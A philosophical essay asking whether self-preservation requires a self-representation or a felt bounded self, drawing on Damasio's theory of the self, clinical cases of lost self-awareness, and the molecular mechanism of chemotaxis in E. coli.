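# Does Self-Preservation Require a Represented, Bounded Self?

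## What it would mean for self-preservation to require a self

Self-preservation is behaviour that tends to keep a system alive or operating, and that occurs because it has this effect. Bacteria, animals, people and some machines show it. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether it depends on a self, partly because "self" can mean a living body, a representation of that body, a feeling of being someone, or an inner owner of one's thoughts. The main relevant accounts are the neurologist Antonio Damasio's account of the self as protagonist, Buddhist accounts of the bounded self and the craving to exist, and the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity and concern for one's own future.

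Two examples from Damasio's *The feeling of what happens* (1999) show how widely self-preservation varies. The first is a single-celled amoeba, which keeps its internal chemistry within the narrow range compatible with life even when conditions outside it change greatly. Physiologists call this kind of regulation homeostasis. The amoeba has no brain and, in Damasio's view, no mind, yet he calls it "bent on staying alive". The second is a pedestrian crossing a street as a car speeds toward her. Her head turns, her eyes track the car, and her heart, gut and skin respond. She feels fear whether she wants to or not, and she jumps clear.

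A process can act on the thing that carries it out without representing that thing. A self-cleaning oven, for example, burns off its own grease without representing itself. So the fact that something stays alive by what it does doesn't show that it has any notion of what it is preserving. That inference relies largely on the word "self" in "self-preservation".

### Three grades of self-preservation

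The second half of the definition, that the behaviour occurs because of its effect, excludes things that merely last. Granite lasts for millions of years because it is hard, but nothing in a piece of granite works to defend the boundary between it and the next piece, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1989) points out in *The Origins of Selves*. The meaning of "because" also varies between systems. For organisms, the usual reading is based on a theory of function set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). In this theory, a trait's function is, roughly, the effect for which natural selection favoured traits of that type. A cell's chemical pumps are self-preserving in this sense because earlier pumps of the same kind kept earlier cells alive. The definition is not limited to things that evolved, since some philosophers also count selection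 through learning, and a designer's intention can give an artefact a function. A planner can instead act because it predicts that the act will keep it going.

The lowest grade of self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system going as conditions change. It includes the amoeba's regulation and much of what happens in the pedestrian, including her blood chemistry and perhaps her leap, if it was a startle reaction. Damasio compares the brain's sensors for this regulation to a field of thermostats, each triggering a correction when a reading leaves its permitted range. He adds that the basic devices run the same way whether a creature wants to live or has no wants.

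Planning to avoid a foreseen threat is one grade higher. The next day the pedestrian walks on to the traffic lights before crossing, because she remembers the car and expects others. No car is present to set off a reflex, so she has to combine what she knows about the road with a prediction of what would happen if she crossed where she did before.

The highest grade is felt concern, when it matters to the pedestrian that she lives. Hunger, pain and fear are all examples. In Nautilus' *I Feel Therefore I Am*, Damasio describes feelings as an assessment, on a sliding scale, of how well an organism is succeeding at living, which it experiences as pleasant or unpleasant. Planning and felt concern can each occur without the other. A man may take his blood-pressure tablets for thirty years without feeling anything about it, and another may panic on a ledge with no plan.

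Damasio uses some of the same words for more than one of these grades. In *Exploring the Minded Brain*, Damasio (1997) says that all organisms have an urge to maintain life, and that a brain capable of making a mind is one special means of fulfilling it. His 1999 book adds that the urge is there whether or not the organism knows of it. That position is clear enough, but "urge" in ordinary English means something felt, so a reader can go from thinking about the amoeba's chemistry to thinking about the pedestrian's fear without noticing the change.

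### Five things called a self

The word "self" is even more ambiguous. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, about 26 notions of it appeared in a single scholarly exchange at the end of the twentieth century, and the psychologist Ulric Neisser had already proposed five essentially different selves. Five senses matter for self-preservation, but they are different from Neisser's five.

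The plainest sense of "self" is the bounded organism, a living body together with whatever separates its inside from its outside. For Damasio, there is no organism without a boundary, whether that is a cell's membrane or a person's skin. Dennett's "minimal self" is close to this, but he means the organisation that maintains the boundary, not the body. A lobster has a minimal self in that it does not eat itself when hungry. On his account, the boundary need not be a membrane or stay fixed. A termite colony has a boundary although its members move about separately, and a hermit crab that moves into a discarded shell extends its boundary to include the shell.

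A self-representation, by contrast, is an internal state whose function is to represent the system that contains it. It is a self-model if it has structure and the system uses it to predict or control what happens to the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that much scientific writing on "the self" is really about such states, and that research on the bodily self, for instance, mostly studies how the brain represents the body.

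The bounded self is the self as it seems from within, a single subject separate from everything that is not "me". The philosopher Miri Albahari gives the fullest definition in *Nirvana and Ownerless Consciousness* (2011). She describes the self that people ordinarily take themselves to be as a "unified, unbrokenly persisting subject of experience" with personal boundaries and a perspective on the world, which seems to own its thoughts and to be somewhat in charge of them. She distinguishes two kinds of ownership. A perspectival owner is only a point of view to which experiences appear. A personal owner is a point of view that someone identifies with, so that it feels like a distinct thing, a me. The pedestrian sees the car loom larger from a particular spot on the road, which involves only perspectival ownership, while the sense that the car is coming at *me* involves personal ownership.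 Albahari holds that this sense of being bounded turns a perspectival owner into a personal one.

The remembered life story extends the self over time. Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, contrasts a minimal self, which has no extension in time, with a narrative self, which involves identity and continuity across the years. The pedestrian's story includes where she grew up and where she was going when the car came. Albahari treats this story as inessential to the felt self, so someone might lose it and still feel like one bounded subject.

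The last kind of self is a persisting metaphysical owner, something that underlies body and mind, has them, and stays the same while they change. Descartes' thinking substance is the best-known Western version. In *What Kind of an Illusion Is the Illusion of Self*, Struhl (2020) lists the features of such a self that Buddhist philosophers deny, including permanence, unity, independence of other things, and executive control over thought and action. He notes that they do not deny a self in every sense, and he uses "person" for the changing set of physical and mental processes that remains.

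One can deny that this owner exists and keep the other four selves. The body still exists, bounded by its skin. A self-representation survives because it represents the organism, which also exists. The life story needs a central character, but that character can be fictional, as in a novel. The felt self is a harder case, because part of what it presents may be exactly such an owner. Albahari notes that it seems to come before our thoughts, as their source, rather than being built out of them. If there is no owner, that appearance is misleading, but it can still affect what people feel and do. Struhl compares it to the Kanizsa square, a figure in which people see the edges of a square that nobody drew. Checking the gaps shows that the edges are not there, but they reappear as soon as the viewer steps away.

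A follower of Descartes will object that experience needs someone to have it. Albahari accepts something like this, since she keeps a real and unified point of view and rejects only the personal owner that seems to surround it. So even if the objection succeeds, it may show only that experience needs a point of view. One can also deny an inner substance without calling selves fictions. *Selfhood as Self-Representation* rejects Cartesian thinking substances but holds that some beings really are organised as selves.

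### What makes a state a representation

Philosophers mostly agree that a representation stands in for something else. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports that they disagree about what standing in requires. The discussion below relies mainly on two conditions for a state to count as a representation. The state must have the job of standing for something, and it must be able to get that thing wrong.

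The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to explain why error matters. Suppose that Joan has a mental state that cats usually cause, and one evening a small fox causes it. If the state simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would have made no mistake. To allow for error, the philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished representation from what he called indication. A state indicates a cat only if a cat is there, so indication can never be false. He proposed that a representation is a state that has the *function* of indicating something. Things do not always perform their functions, so a state could be about cats even when only a fox is there.

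A physical boundary does not meet these conditions. A cell membrane can fail by leaking, but a leak is a malfunction rather than a mistake, because the membrane's job is to keep things in and out, not to represent where the cell ends. In some people, the represented boundary differs from the physical one. Albahari mentions patients who feel that their paralysed limb does not belong to them, although their skin still encloses it. Their experience of the limb is mistaken, and it can be mistaken only because it represents whether the limb is theirs.

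It is harder to say whether the immune system represents anything. It evolved to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, and in autoimmune disease it attacks the wrong target, which looks very much like error. Dennett nevertheless says that antibodies represent their targets only as locks represent the keys that open them. The philosopher William Ramsey, whose argument Ward sets out, similarly argues that reacting reliably to infection is not representing it. If it were, he says, representation would be everywhere and the term would explain nothing. Others think Ramsey dismisses such detectors too quickly. The dispute matters for self-preservation because, on a generous standard, almost anything that regulates itself has representations of some sort, so the claim that self-preservation needs them is easy to defend but rather empty. A strict standard gives the claim content but also exposes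 it to counterexamples.

Ward's own proposal concerns states that direct behaviour instead of describing the world. She argues that such a state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours as conditions vary. A motor neuron that makes one muscle contract is only a trigger. By that test, a state that kept a cell's salt level steady by whichever of several routes was available would be a better candidate than a reflex. But it would represent the salt level, which is not obviously the same as representing the cell. Dennett makes a related point about the hermit crab. Its inborn design implies that it will have a shell, and so represents the crab as having one in a very weak, tacit sense. The crab does not represent *itself* as having a shell, because its design makes that unnecessary.

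### Four claims

"Self-preservation requires a self" can now mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour claim | Any self-preserving behaviour requires a self-representation | A system that preserves itself by a mechanism in which no part has the job of standing for the system |
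| Planning claim | Flexible, foresighted self-preservation requires a self-representation | A planner that foresees and avoids new threats to itself, though nothing in its model of the world stands for it |
| Urgency claim | Felt urgency about one's survival requires a sense of being a bounded self | People who feel that urgency while the sense of being a bounded self is absent |
| Belief claim | Special concern for one's own future requires believing in a self that persists | People who do not believe in such a self and keep the special concern |

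The behaviour claim implies the planning claim, because if all self-preservation needs a self-representation, planned self-preservation does too. A counterexample to the planning claim would therefore refute both. A cell that preserved itself without a self-representation would refute only the behaviour claim, since nobody supposes that the cell plans. The best evidence on either claim is an understood mechanism. Behaviour alone is not enough, because the same leap out of the road could come from a reflex or from a detailed model of one's own body.

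All four claims are about necessary conditions, not sufficient ones. The urgency claim is therefore compatible with a patient who has a firm sense of being one bounded subject but does not care whether he lives. A meditator who loses the sense of self and the fear of death together also fits the claim, which predicts this pattern, although some third change could have removed both.

Evidence on the urgency claim has to come largely from people's reports, which are hard to interpret. Millière and Metzinger (2020), in *Radical disruptions of self-consciousness*, point out that people can lose one form of self-consciousness and keep others. For example, a person may stop feeling that her body is hers but remain self-conscious in other ways. A report that "the self disappeared" is therefore of little use unless we know which form was lost. They list candidates for more complete loss, including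 some psychedelic states, advanced meditation and certain epileptic seizures. They also warn that looking inward may restore the missing sense of self, much as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. Some theorists, including Damasio, hold that every conscious state includes some sense of self. If so, fear always includes one, but so does every other conscious state, and we would still need to show that the self involved is bounded.

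The belief claim looks easier to test because one can ask people what they believe, but their answers may not be enough. Struhl distinguishes a false belief, which argument might remove, from an illusion built into how experience seems, which argument leaves in place. A philosopher who rejects the persisting self but still dreads her own death might be a counterexample to the belief claim, or she might still believe, at some level, what she has argued against. We cannot tell which from her stated opinion.

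### Whether protection comes first

The four claims all make protection depend on some kind of self, but the dependence may run the other way, with protection producing the sense of self. In Dennett's evolutionary version, early replicators resisted decay, and anything that tries to preserve itself has to draw a boundary between itself and the rest of the world, or it will waste effort preserving everything. He sums up where the boundary falls with the slogan "You are what you control and care for." On this view, a hermit crab's shell falls inside the boundary because the crab has taken it over and uses it for shelter.

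In *Mental self*, Damasio (2003) argues that the brain's pathways for mapping the body evolved because a brain needs an up-to-date account of the body to regulate it, not because they served to build a self. On this account, the same pathways later became the basis for the sense of being someone.

Neither argument fully establishes that self-protection produces a felt sense of self. Dennett's argument concerns the boundary an organism defends, but doesn't by itself show that the organism feels that boundary; a lobster might defend one without feeling it. Damasio's argument concerns what the maps were originally for, which leaves open whether guarding a limb helps make it feel like one's own in people today. Protecting the body and feeling that it is one's own might also both arise from bodily regulation, without either producing the other.

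Even if protection came before the self, it might have come to depend on the self later, as most trade now depends on money, though trade came first. Protective behaviour that existed before any self-representation would refute the behaviour claim, but not the other three. Those concern planning, feeling and belief, which could have come to depend on a self much later.

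## Damasio's account of the self as protagonist

Damasio's account of the self starts with a body that already keeps itself alive and adds three stages. The protoself is a set of unconscious maps of the body in the brain. The core self is the momentary sense that something is happening to oneself. The autobiographical self draws on memories and plans. Damasio has revised the account since 1999, and the revisions affect what he can say about self-preservation.

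### Boundaries and body maps

Damasio lists four things a simple organism needs to survive: a boundary, an internal structure, a way to correct its internal states, and a narrow range within which those states can vary. The French biologist Claude Bernard called the environment inside the boundary the internal milieu. Damasio thinks the same list might describe the origins of the sense of self, because people also take themselves to be single, bounded and much the same from day to day. So far this is only a resemblance, since an amoeba has everything on the list and Damasio does not credit it with a self.

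Animals with complicated bodies have to keep many organs within safe limits at once, and their brains do this using constant signals from inside the body. Nerves carry signals from the gut, heart and muscles, while the bloodstream carries hormones and glucose, which some brain cells detect directly. Regions in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and parts of the cortex use these signals to map the body's current state, and many of these regions also regulate the body. Damasio calls the whole collection of maps the protoself. He insists that it perceives nothing and knows nothing. Its parts lie in several regions, so it is not a little person somewhere in the head.

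Whether the protoself counts as a self-representation depends on what its maps are for. Damasio defines a representation as a pattern consistently related to something. Mosca (2000), in *A Review Essay on Antonio Damasio's The Feeling of What Happens*, objects that this is much too simple, because representations can be mistaken, as when people feel pain in a limb they have lost. Damasio's claim that body maps evolved because the brain needs them for regulation suggests a way to fix the definition. If a map's function is to track the body, it is wrong when it tracks the body badly. On that reading, the protoself is a self-representation, and even a self-model, because the brain uses it to control the body. But a map of blood sugar represents blood sugar, and Damasio would need a further argument to show that many such maps together represent the organism.

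### Why the body could anchor a single self

In Damasio's view, every kind of self has to provide continuity of reference. When a woman says that she has changed her mind about corporations, her ideas about corporations have changed, but the "she" has not, or not nearly as much. Something in the brain must therefore stay fairly constant while sights and thoughts come and go.

Damasio gives two reasons for thinking that maps of the body provide the stability a self needs. The body's design and workings stay largely the same throughout life, and the brain never stops mapping them. He gives the example of a reader who looks up from the page and then back. The reader's visual areas map the page, then the room, then the page again, while the body-sensing areas map the same body throughout because they can map nothing else. The body's chemistry also varies very little, since an organism whose chemistry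 strayed far would die. Most of the body's cells last less than a year, but the body stays largely the same because the plan by which it replaces them persists.

The body also helps to explain why there is only one self. Damasio remarks that nobody has ever met a person with two bodies. In dissociative identity disorder, several personalities may seem to share a body, but only one controls it at a time. He adds that an organism with more than one self would be bad at staying alive.

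Constancy explains why the self seems to stay the same better than it explains why the self seems to have a boundary. Someone who never left a room with a humming refrigerator would also hear something constant, but would not take the hum for herself. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) offers a better candidate for what separates inside from outside. The nervous system lies entirely within the body and can act on it directly. When signals of an injury arrive, the nervous system can produce pain, and can also release chemicals that treat the damage and dull the pain. It cannot act this directly on anything outside the body.

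### How the organism becomes a protagonist

The core self arises when an object affects the organism. Damasio uses "object" broadly, so it can be a car, a toothache or a remembered face. As the brain forms an image of the object, the body changes. The eyes have to focus and the heart may speed up, and the brain's maps of the body change too. Other brain structures then form second-order maps, or maps of other maps, which represent the body as it was, the arrival of the object, and the body as it has become. Damasio compares the result to a story without words, whose characters are the organism and the object. The core self is the organism as it appears in that story. Nobody watches the story from outside, and the core self lasts only as long as the story does. It seems continuous because new objects keep starting new stories.

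In his 2003 essay, Damasio calls this self a "protagonist" for the objects and events in a person's mind. The protagonist is valuable as a point of reference because it lets a person experience things from a single perspective and, at a more complex level, take the mental processes to be her own. These two abilities are close to Albahari's perspectival and personal ownership, and she uses Damasio's work in her account.

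The autobiographical self extends the core self over time. It consists of remembered facts about a person's life and the future she expects. Each fact that comes to mind acts as a new object and prompts a new moment of core self, so the autobiographical self depends on the core self, but not the reverse. Damasio places the ability to sense the possibility of one's own death at the autobiographical level. If he is right, a creature with only a core self could fear an approaching car but could not dread death.

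The pedestrian in the road shows how the levels fit together. Before the car appears, her brain is already mapping her posture, heartbeat and blood chemistry. As the image of the car grows on her retinas, her body's reactions to it alter her protoself. According to Damasio, her brain now has what it needs to build her perspective on the car, but she does not yet experience that perspective. It is still useful, because a leap to safety has to start from where her own body is, not from where an onlooker is. When second-order maps relate the car to the changes in her body, she knows that the car is frightening *her*. Through her autobiographical self, she knows where she was going and, the next day, why she is walking on to the traffic lights.

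Damasio doesn't say exactly when in this sequence she jumps. If she jumps before the second-order maps form, her leap depends on a representation of her body but not on any sense of being someone.

### What the self adds to the urge to live

Damasio's position on the behaviour claim, that all self-preservation needs a self-representation, has hardly changed since he wrote about the amoeba in 1999. In a 2026 Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, he says, "Bacteria are self-regulated without having a self." Damasio and Damasio explain that bacteria and plants respond intelligently to their surroundings but do not represent the problem they are solving.

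Much human self-preservation needs no conscious self either. Damasio's 1997 lectures describe inborn circuits in the older parts of the brain that produce no mental images, but without which people could not breathe, seek food or avoid predators. These circuits are weaker evidence against the behaviour claim than bacteria are, because they lie partly in the regions that make up the protoself. A self-representation may well be involved, even though the person is not aware of it.

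Damasio thinks the conscious self adds a connection between this old machinery and thought. Inherited responses work in the kind of environment they evolved in. An animal that meets something new does better if it can imagine what hasn't happened yet, and better still if it mainly imagines what might happen to itself. Damasio says consciousness achieves this by giving the animal a concern for itself that is present in all its thinking.

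This comes close to the planning claim, that foresighted self-preservation requires a self-representation. But it describes how evolution solved the problem in animals, and doesn't rule out other solutions. Damasio's own behaviour also suggests that the conscious self needn't supervise every plan. He describes climbing the stairs with a book in one hand and coffee in the other. He moved the cup to his other hand, tucked the book under his arm and picked up two pens, and noticed the plan only when he saw his hand shaped to grasp them.

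Damasio can't mean that the represented self creates the drive to stay alive, because his amoeba has that drive and no self. Some of his remarks could suggest otherwise. He writes that the sense of self turns all of behaviour and thought toward self-preservation, and that it is indispensable for survival. But he is talking about survival in a complex environment, where a person must find food and notice danger. The self lets this existing drive influence what the person thinks about.

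The stronger thesis might still be true of *felt* urgency, and Damasio's revisions to his account bear on this. In 1999 he distinguished an emotion, which is a bodily and neural response, from the feeling of that emotion, and both of these from knowing that one has the feeling. Only knowing required the core self. In *Self Comes to Mind* (2010), which Tougaw (2013) quotes at length in *The Feeling of What Happens & Self Comes to Mind*, the protoself produces "primordial feelings", which arise whenever a person is awake and range from pleasure to pain. Damasio and Damasio (2024) treat homeostatic feelings such as hunger, thirst and pain as the beginning of consciousness. They suggest that the self arises when these feelings combine with images of the surroundings, giving the organism a perspective on what is around it.

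If that is right, an animal could feel hunger before it had any sense of being separate from the world, which counts against the urgency claim. A defender of that claim could reply that hunger is always about the animal that has it, and Damasio and Damasio do say that such feelings inform us that we exist. But this would be a very thin self, without the contrast with the surroundings that the outward images are supposed to add. So the idea that an animal can feel urgency without a *bounded* self fits the later account better than the 1999 version.

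The later account also makes it less clear that feelings represent the body. Lundh (2025), in *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, reviews Damasio's 2021 book, in which signals from the body mix so closely with nerve signals that a feeling is not an ordinary perception of the body. Lundh infers that nobody feels tired and then finds out that she wasn't. If feelings can't be wrong, they fail one of the conditions for being representations. But phantom pain suggests that they can be wrong about some things, such as where in the body the trouble is, even if not about whether it hurts. Fuchs (2012), in *The Feeling of Being Alive*, goes further: he thinks self-awareness expresses the life of the organism as a whole and is not a self-model located anywhere in it.

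### Patients who are awake but show no concern

Damasio's main evidence that the self matters comes from people who lose it while awake. In an absence seizure, a form of epilepsy, the patient stops mid-sentence and stares. If the seizure is long, he may start moving again without regaining consciousness, which neurologists call an automatism. He might drink from a glass, get up, open the door and walk down the corridor, and in extreme cases out into the street. Each action suits the object in front of him, but the actions together serve no purpose. His face stays blank. He is bewildered when the episode ends and never remembers it.

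Akinetic mutism lasts much longer. A patient whom Damasio calls L had a stroke that damaged the inner surface of both frontal lobes, including part of the cingulate cortex. For most of six months she lay still and silent, often with her eyes open. She could follow a moving person with her eyes for a few moments, pull up her bedcovers and, after much coaxing, say her name. She never seemed worried about herself or anything else. After she recovered, she recalled no fear, anxiety or wish to communicate, and she did not describe having been trapped in a body that would not move.

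| Condition | Awake? | Sense of self, as Damasio describes it | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | No | None | None |
| Epileptic automatism | Yes | None, or almost none | None |
| Akinetic mutism | Yes | None for most of the illness | None |
| Severe amnesia | Yes | Core self intact, life story badly reduced | Basic emotions normal |
| Locked-in syndrome (conscious, but able to move only the eyes) | Yes | Intact | Present but muted |

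The argument that concern for oneself depends on the sense of self rests on patients such as L, who are awake but have neither. These patients have also lost the ability to plan and sustain attention, and L lost almost all movement. A person who can't keep a danger in mind for more than a few seconds will not worry about it, even if her sense of self is intact.

It is harder to be sure that the self is gone. A patient who forgets an automatism may have experienced it without storing a memory of it, and Damasio himself allows that the dimmest form of core consciousness may survive. Cavanna and Ali (2011), in *Epilepsy*, report that generalised seizures leave very little responsiveness or experience, while partial seizures, which Damasio also links with automatisms, disturb consciousness more selectively. L's report is better evidence, because she remembered that in the last days before she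 began to answer questions, she heard them and felt that she had nothing to say. By then she probably had some sense of self but still no distress. The urgency claim allows for such a patient, but her case suggests that something besides the self was missing.

The lack of concern is the best supported part of the argument, but its cause is uncertain. Damasio explains it by saying that emotion and core consciousness depend on some of the same brain structures, so one injury can remove both. If so, neither loss need have caused the other. The later theory even suggests that losing homeostatic feelings could cause the loss of the self, since the self is built from them. To show that losing the self caused the lack of concern, one would need a patient who had lost the self but whose emotional mechanisms still worked.

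The other rows of the table add a little evidence. People with severe amnesia keep their basic emotions, so fear does not require a full life story. Locked-in patients know exactly who they are and what has happened to them, yet Damasio reports that they seem calmer than one would expect, which he attributes to paralysis reducing their emotional reactions. The strength of a person's alarm can evidently change with what her body does while her sense of self stays the same.

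Brainstem damage provides a separate argument. Damage at the back of the upper brainstem, where many body-mapping structures lie close together, can cause coma, whereas damage a few millimetres further forward causes locked-in syndrome. Damasio told Nautilus that every patient he had studied with a complete loss of consciousness had brainstem damage. An obvious objection is that this region also controls waking and sleeping. Damasio replies that the structures for body mapping and wakefulness are too closely interwoven to work independently, and that some comatose patients have normal electrical brain activity, which might mean that their wakefulness structures still function. He admits that the anatomical evidence is incomplete. Even if he is right, coma removes every experience at once, so it can't show that urgency depends on the self in particular. It does show that a body can regulate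 itself without one, since a comatose patient's heart, lungs and kidneys keep working with some intensive-care support.

### Searle's and Mosca's objections

The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the 2010 book in The New York Review of Books, argues that Damasio's explanation of consciousness is circular. Damasio says that a mind becomes conscious when the brain adds a self to it. Searle asks whether that self is already conscious. If it isn't, Damasio hasn't explained why adding it to an unconscious mind should produce consciousness. If it is, he has used consciousness to explain consciousness. Searle thinks the text supports the second reading, because Damasio describes even the protoself in terms of feelings.

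Damasio can reply that in 1999 he separated the problem of how patterns in the brain become mental images from the problem of how a sense of self arises among them, and claimed to address only the second. Starting from feelings is not circular if the aim is to explain the self. The 2024 paper more or less takes this approach. It starts with conscious feelings, builds the self out of them, and tries to explain the feelings by the unusual properties of the nerves in the body's interior. Many of these nerves lack the fatty insulation that other nerves have, so chemicals around them can affect their signals. This describes how body and nerves interact, but it doesn't answer Searle's question of why the interaction should feel like anything.

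Searle prefers the opposite order, in which consciousness produces the sense of self. He thinks normal consciousness comes with a sense of self but some pathological forms lack it. If he is right, a person could in principle feel something without having a sense of self, and the urgency claim would depend on whether anyone in that state ever fears for their life. His objection doesn't affect the behaviour claim, because a body map can help keep an animal alive whether or not it explains consciousness.

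Mosca questions whether Damasio's account has enough levels. Damasio says that we are conscious of the core self, which is itself conscious of changes in the protoself, and Mosca asks who "we" are. If "we" are a further self, the theory needs another level and a place in the brain to put it. Damasio has a fair answer, since the knower is part of the wordless story and "we" can mean the organism. He has more trouble with feelings, because he separates having a feeling from knowing that one has it. Mosca thinks this requires a third level of mapping that Damasio never locates.

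Suppose the pedestrian has the feeling of fear but has not yet formed the second-order maps. She may already be afraid in the ordinary sense, in which case felt urgency doesn't need the core self. Otherwise, it is unclear in what sense she *has* the feeling. Mosca also notes that people sometimes scream with rage without realising it. This fits the idea that emotion can occur without self-awareness, but the person screaming presumably still has a self, so the example doesn't show urgency without one.

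### Machines with nothing to lose

Damasio thinks present machines lack the kind of vulnerability that gives rise to concern. He told Nautilus that an AI system does not get hungry or thirsty, and that a computer with electricity is not at risk of dying. Someone could disconnect a robot or take an axe to it, but he calls this a different kind of vulnerability from that of a body that is born, grows, declines and dies. He allows that a machine with a body might develop some form of consciousness, though not like ours, and adds that nobody knows enough about robots.

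Put this way, the contrast is weaker than it could be, because robots also wear out and their batteries run down. Damasio's 1999 book supports a sharper contrast. It describes a living body as always close to collapse and surviving only because it keeps rebuilding itself. A robot switched off for a month can usually start again, but an animal that stopped regulating itself for an hour could not. This difference is a reason to doubt that a machine *feels* concern, but not that it could protect itself, because on Damasio's account bacteria do that without feeling anything.

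In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials with many sensors, and giving them the task of keeping their own internal conditions within a safe range. Such a robot would have something at stake in its actions, and Man and Damasio thought it might come to have an equivalent of feelings, which it would use to judge how well it was doing. The vulnerable body and its regulation come first in this design, and any concern would have to develop from them. Such concern would be hard to recognise. A robot that withdrew from heat and sought out its charger would be regulating itself, but bacteria also regulate themselves, and Damasio denies that they feel.

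## Staying alive without a representation of oneself

Damasio says that bacteria regulate themselves without having a self. If he is right, the behaviour claim, that any self-preserving behaviour requires a self-representation, is false. Biologists know almost molecule by molecule how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* steers toward food, so we can check whether any part of that mechanism has the function of representing the cell.

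### How a bacterium steers

*E. coli* swims with six to eight flagella, stiff filaments that small motors rotate. When the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a new direction. *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* (Othmer, Xin and Xue, 2013) gives about one second for the average run and a tenth of a second for the average tumble. The cell cannot aim at food. But if it tumbles less often while conditions are improving, its runs toward food last longer than its runs away, and over many runs it drifts toward the food, a behavior called chemotaxis.

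The signal that controls tumbling starts at receptors in the cell's membrane, which bind molecules such as the amino acid aspartate. Inside the cell, the receptors hold an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to a small protein called CheY. CheY with a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. When aspartate binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries a phosphate, and the cell keeps running. Another protein removes the phosphate from CheY, so an old signal soon fades.

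With this pathway alone, tumbling would depend on how much aspartate was present, not on whether the amount was rising. A slower process makes the cell respond to the change. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. Methyl groups make CheA more active, and CheB works faster when CheA is active. So when aspartate suppresses CheA, CheB slows down, methyl groups build up, and CheA returns to its usual activity even though the aspartate is still there. Because this takes a few seconds, the number of methyl groups lags behind the aspartate level, and CheA's activity reflects the difference between the current level and the level a few seconds ago.

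Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, worked out how bacteria compare concentrations over time by tethering cells and exposing them to brief changes in concentration. The cells weighted the past second positively and the three seconds before it negatively, and responded to the difference. Mutants without working versions of the two methylation enzymes did not make this comparison.

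| What changes | What it follows | What it affects | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of CheA | Aspartate at the cell's surface | How much CheY carries a phosphate | About 0.05 seconds |
| CheY carrying a phosphate | Activity of CheA | Which way the motors turn | Motors respond about 0.2 seconds after a stimulus |
| Methyl groups on the receptors | Activity of CheA over the past few seconds | How active CheA is at a given level of aspartate | A few seconds |

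The shortest time comes from *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021). Estimates of the longest, the adaptation time, vary with the method. Othmer and colleagues report that the motors return to normal about four seconds after a modest stimulus, while Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured an adaptation time of 7.4 seconds in CheA's activity.

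Mattingly and colleagues also find that the quantity that matters for climbing a gradient is the rate of change of the logarithm of concentration, or roughly the percentage by which the food supply rises or falls each second. In a gradient a centimetre long, a typical cell gets about 0.01 bits of information per second on this quantity, equivalent to answering one yes-or-no question every hundred seconds. It nevertheless climbs almost as fast as that much information allows.

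Whether any of this counts as representation is debatable. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) suddenly moved bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to a higher one. The cells swam unusually smoothly, as if they were climbing a gradient, although no direction was better than any other. One could say that the cell misrepresented its surroundings as improving in the direction it was going. A stricter philosopher such as Ramsey would call this a reliable reaction to an unusual stimulus. Even on the first reading, the cell would be misrepresenting its surroundings rather than itself. The methyl groups do follow the cell's own chemistry, but they serve as a baseline for comparing one level of aspartate with another.

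The pathway also doesn't need to detect whether the food benefits the cell. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it cannot use as food and ignores others that it uses extensively. As Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) recount in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, most researchers concluded that the bacterium responds to how a chemical excites its receptors, not to how the chemical affects its metabolism.

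Bacteria can follow a gradient even without comparing the present with the past. Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, deleted the gene for CheR, which left cells that could swim but not follow gradients. They then selected for spreading through soft agar over 30 rounds of growth. The evolved strains regained up to about half of the normal strain's spread. In one, attractant lengthened runs both up and down the gradient, but lengthened the upward runs more. Its receptors showed no adaptation over several minutes, yet it drifted up the gradient about as well as the normal strain the experiment started from, after adjusting for swimming speed.

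Chemotaxis also meets the second half of the definition of self-preservation, that the behaviour occurs because of its effect. Mattingly and colleagues note that chemotaxis gives bacteria an advantage over undirected swimming where food is unevenly spread. Present cells have the pathway because it helped earlier cells feed. So *E. coli* is a counterexample to the behaviour claim unless something else in the cell represents the cell itself.

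### When the signal comes from inside the cell

The best candidate is a receptor called Aer, whose sensing part lies inside the cell. It tracks the chemical state of the machinery that extracts energy from food. Bhattarai, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor*, found that hydrogen peroxide, which damages cells, made the motors reverse direction about 65 times a minute instead of 39. This is how motors respond when a cell swims into something harmful, and the extra tumbles give it more chances to turn away. The avoidance disappeared in cells without Aer and in cells with extra amounts of an enzyme that breaks down peroxide. With the antibiotic kanamycin, the motors at first behaved as if the drug were an attractant, and the avoidance began only after about six minutes.

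Aer's function is therefore to track something about the cell's own condition, and the early response to kanamycin might count as an error. But it tracks only one aspect of the cell's energy chemistry, not the cell itself. Damasio's body maps raised the same difficulty. Aer's signal joins those from the other receptors at CheA, and together they change how often the cell tumbles. The pathway uses information about the cell without needing to represent whose energy is running low.

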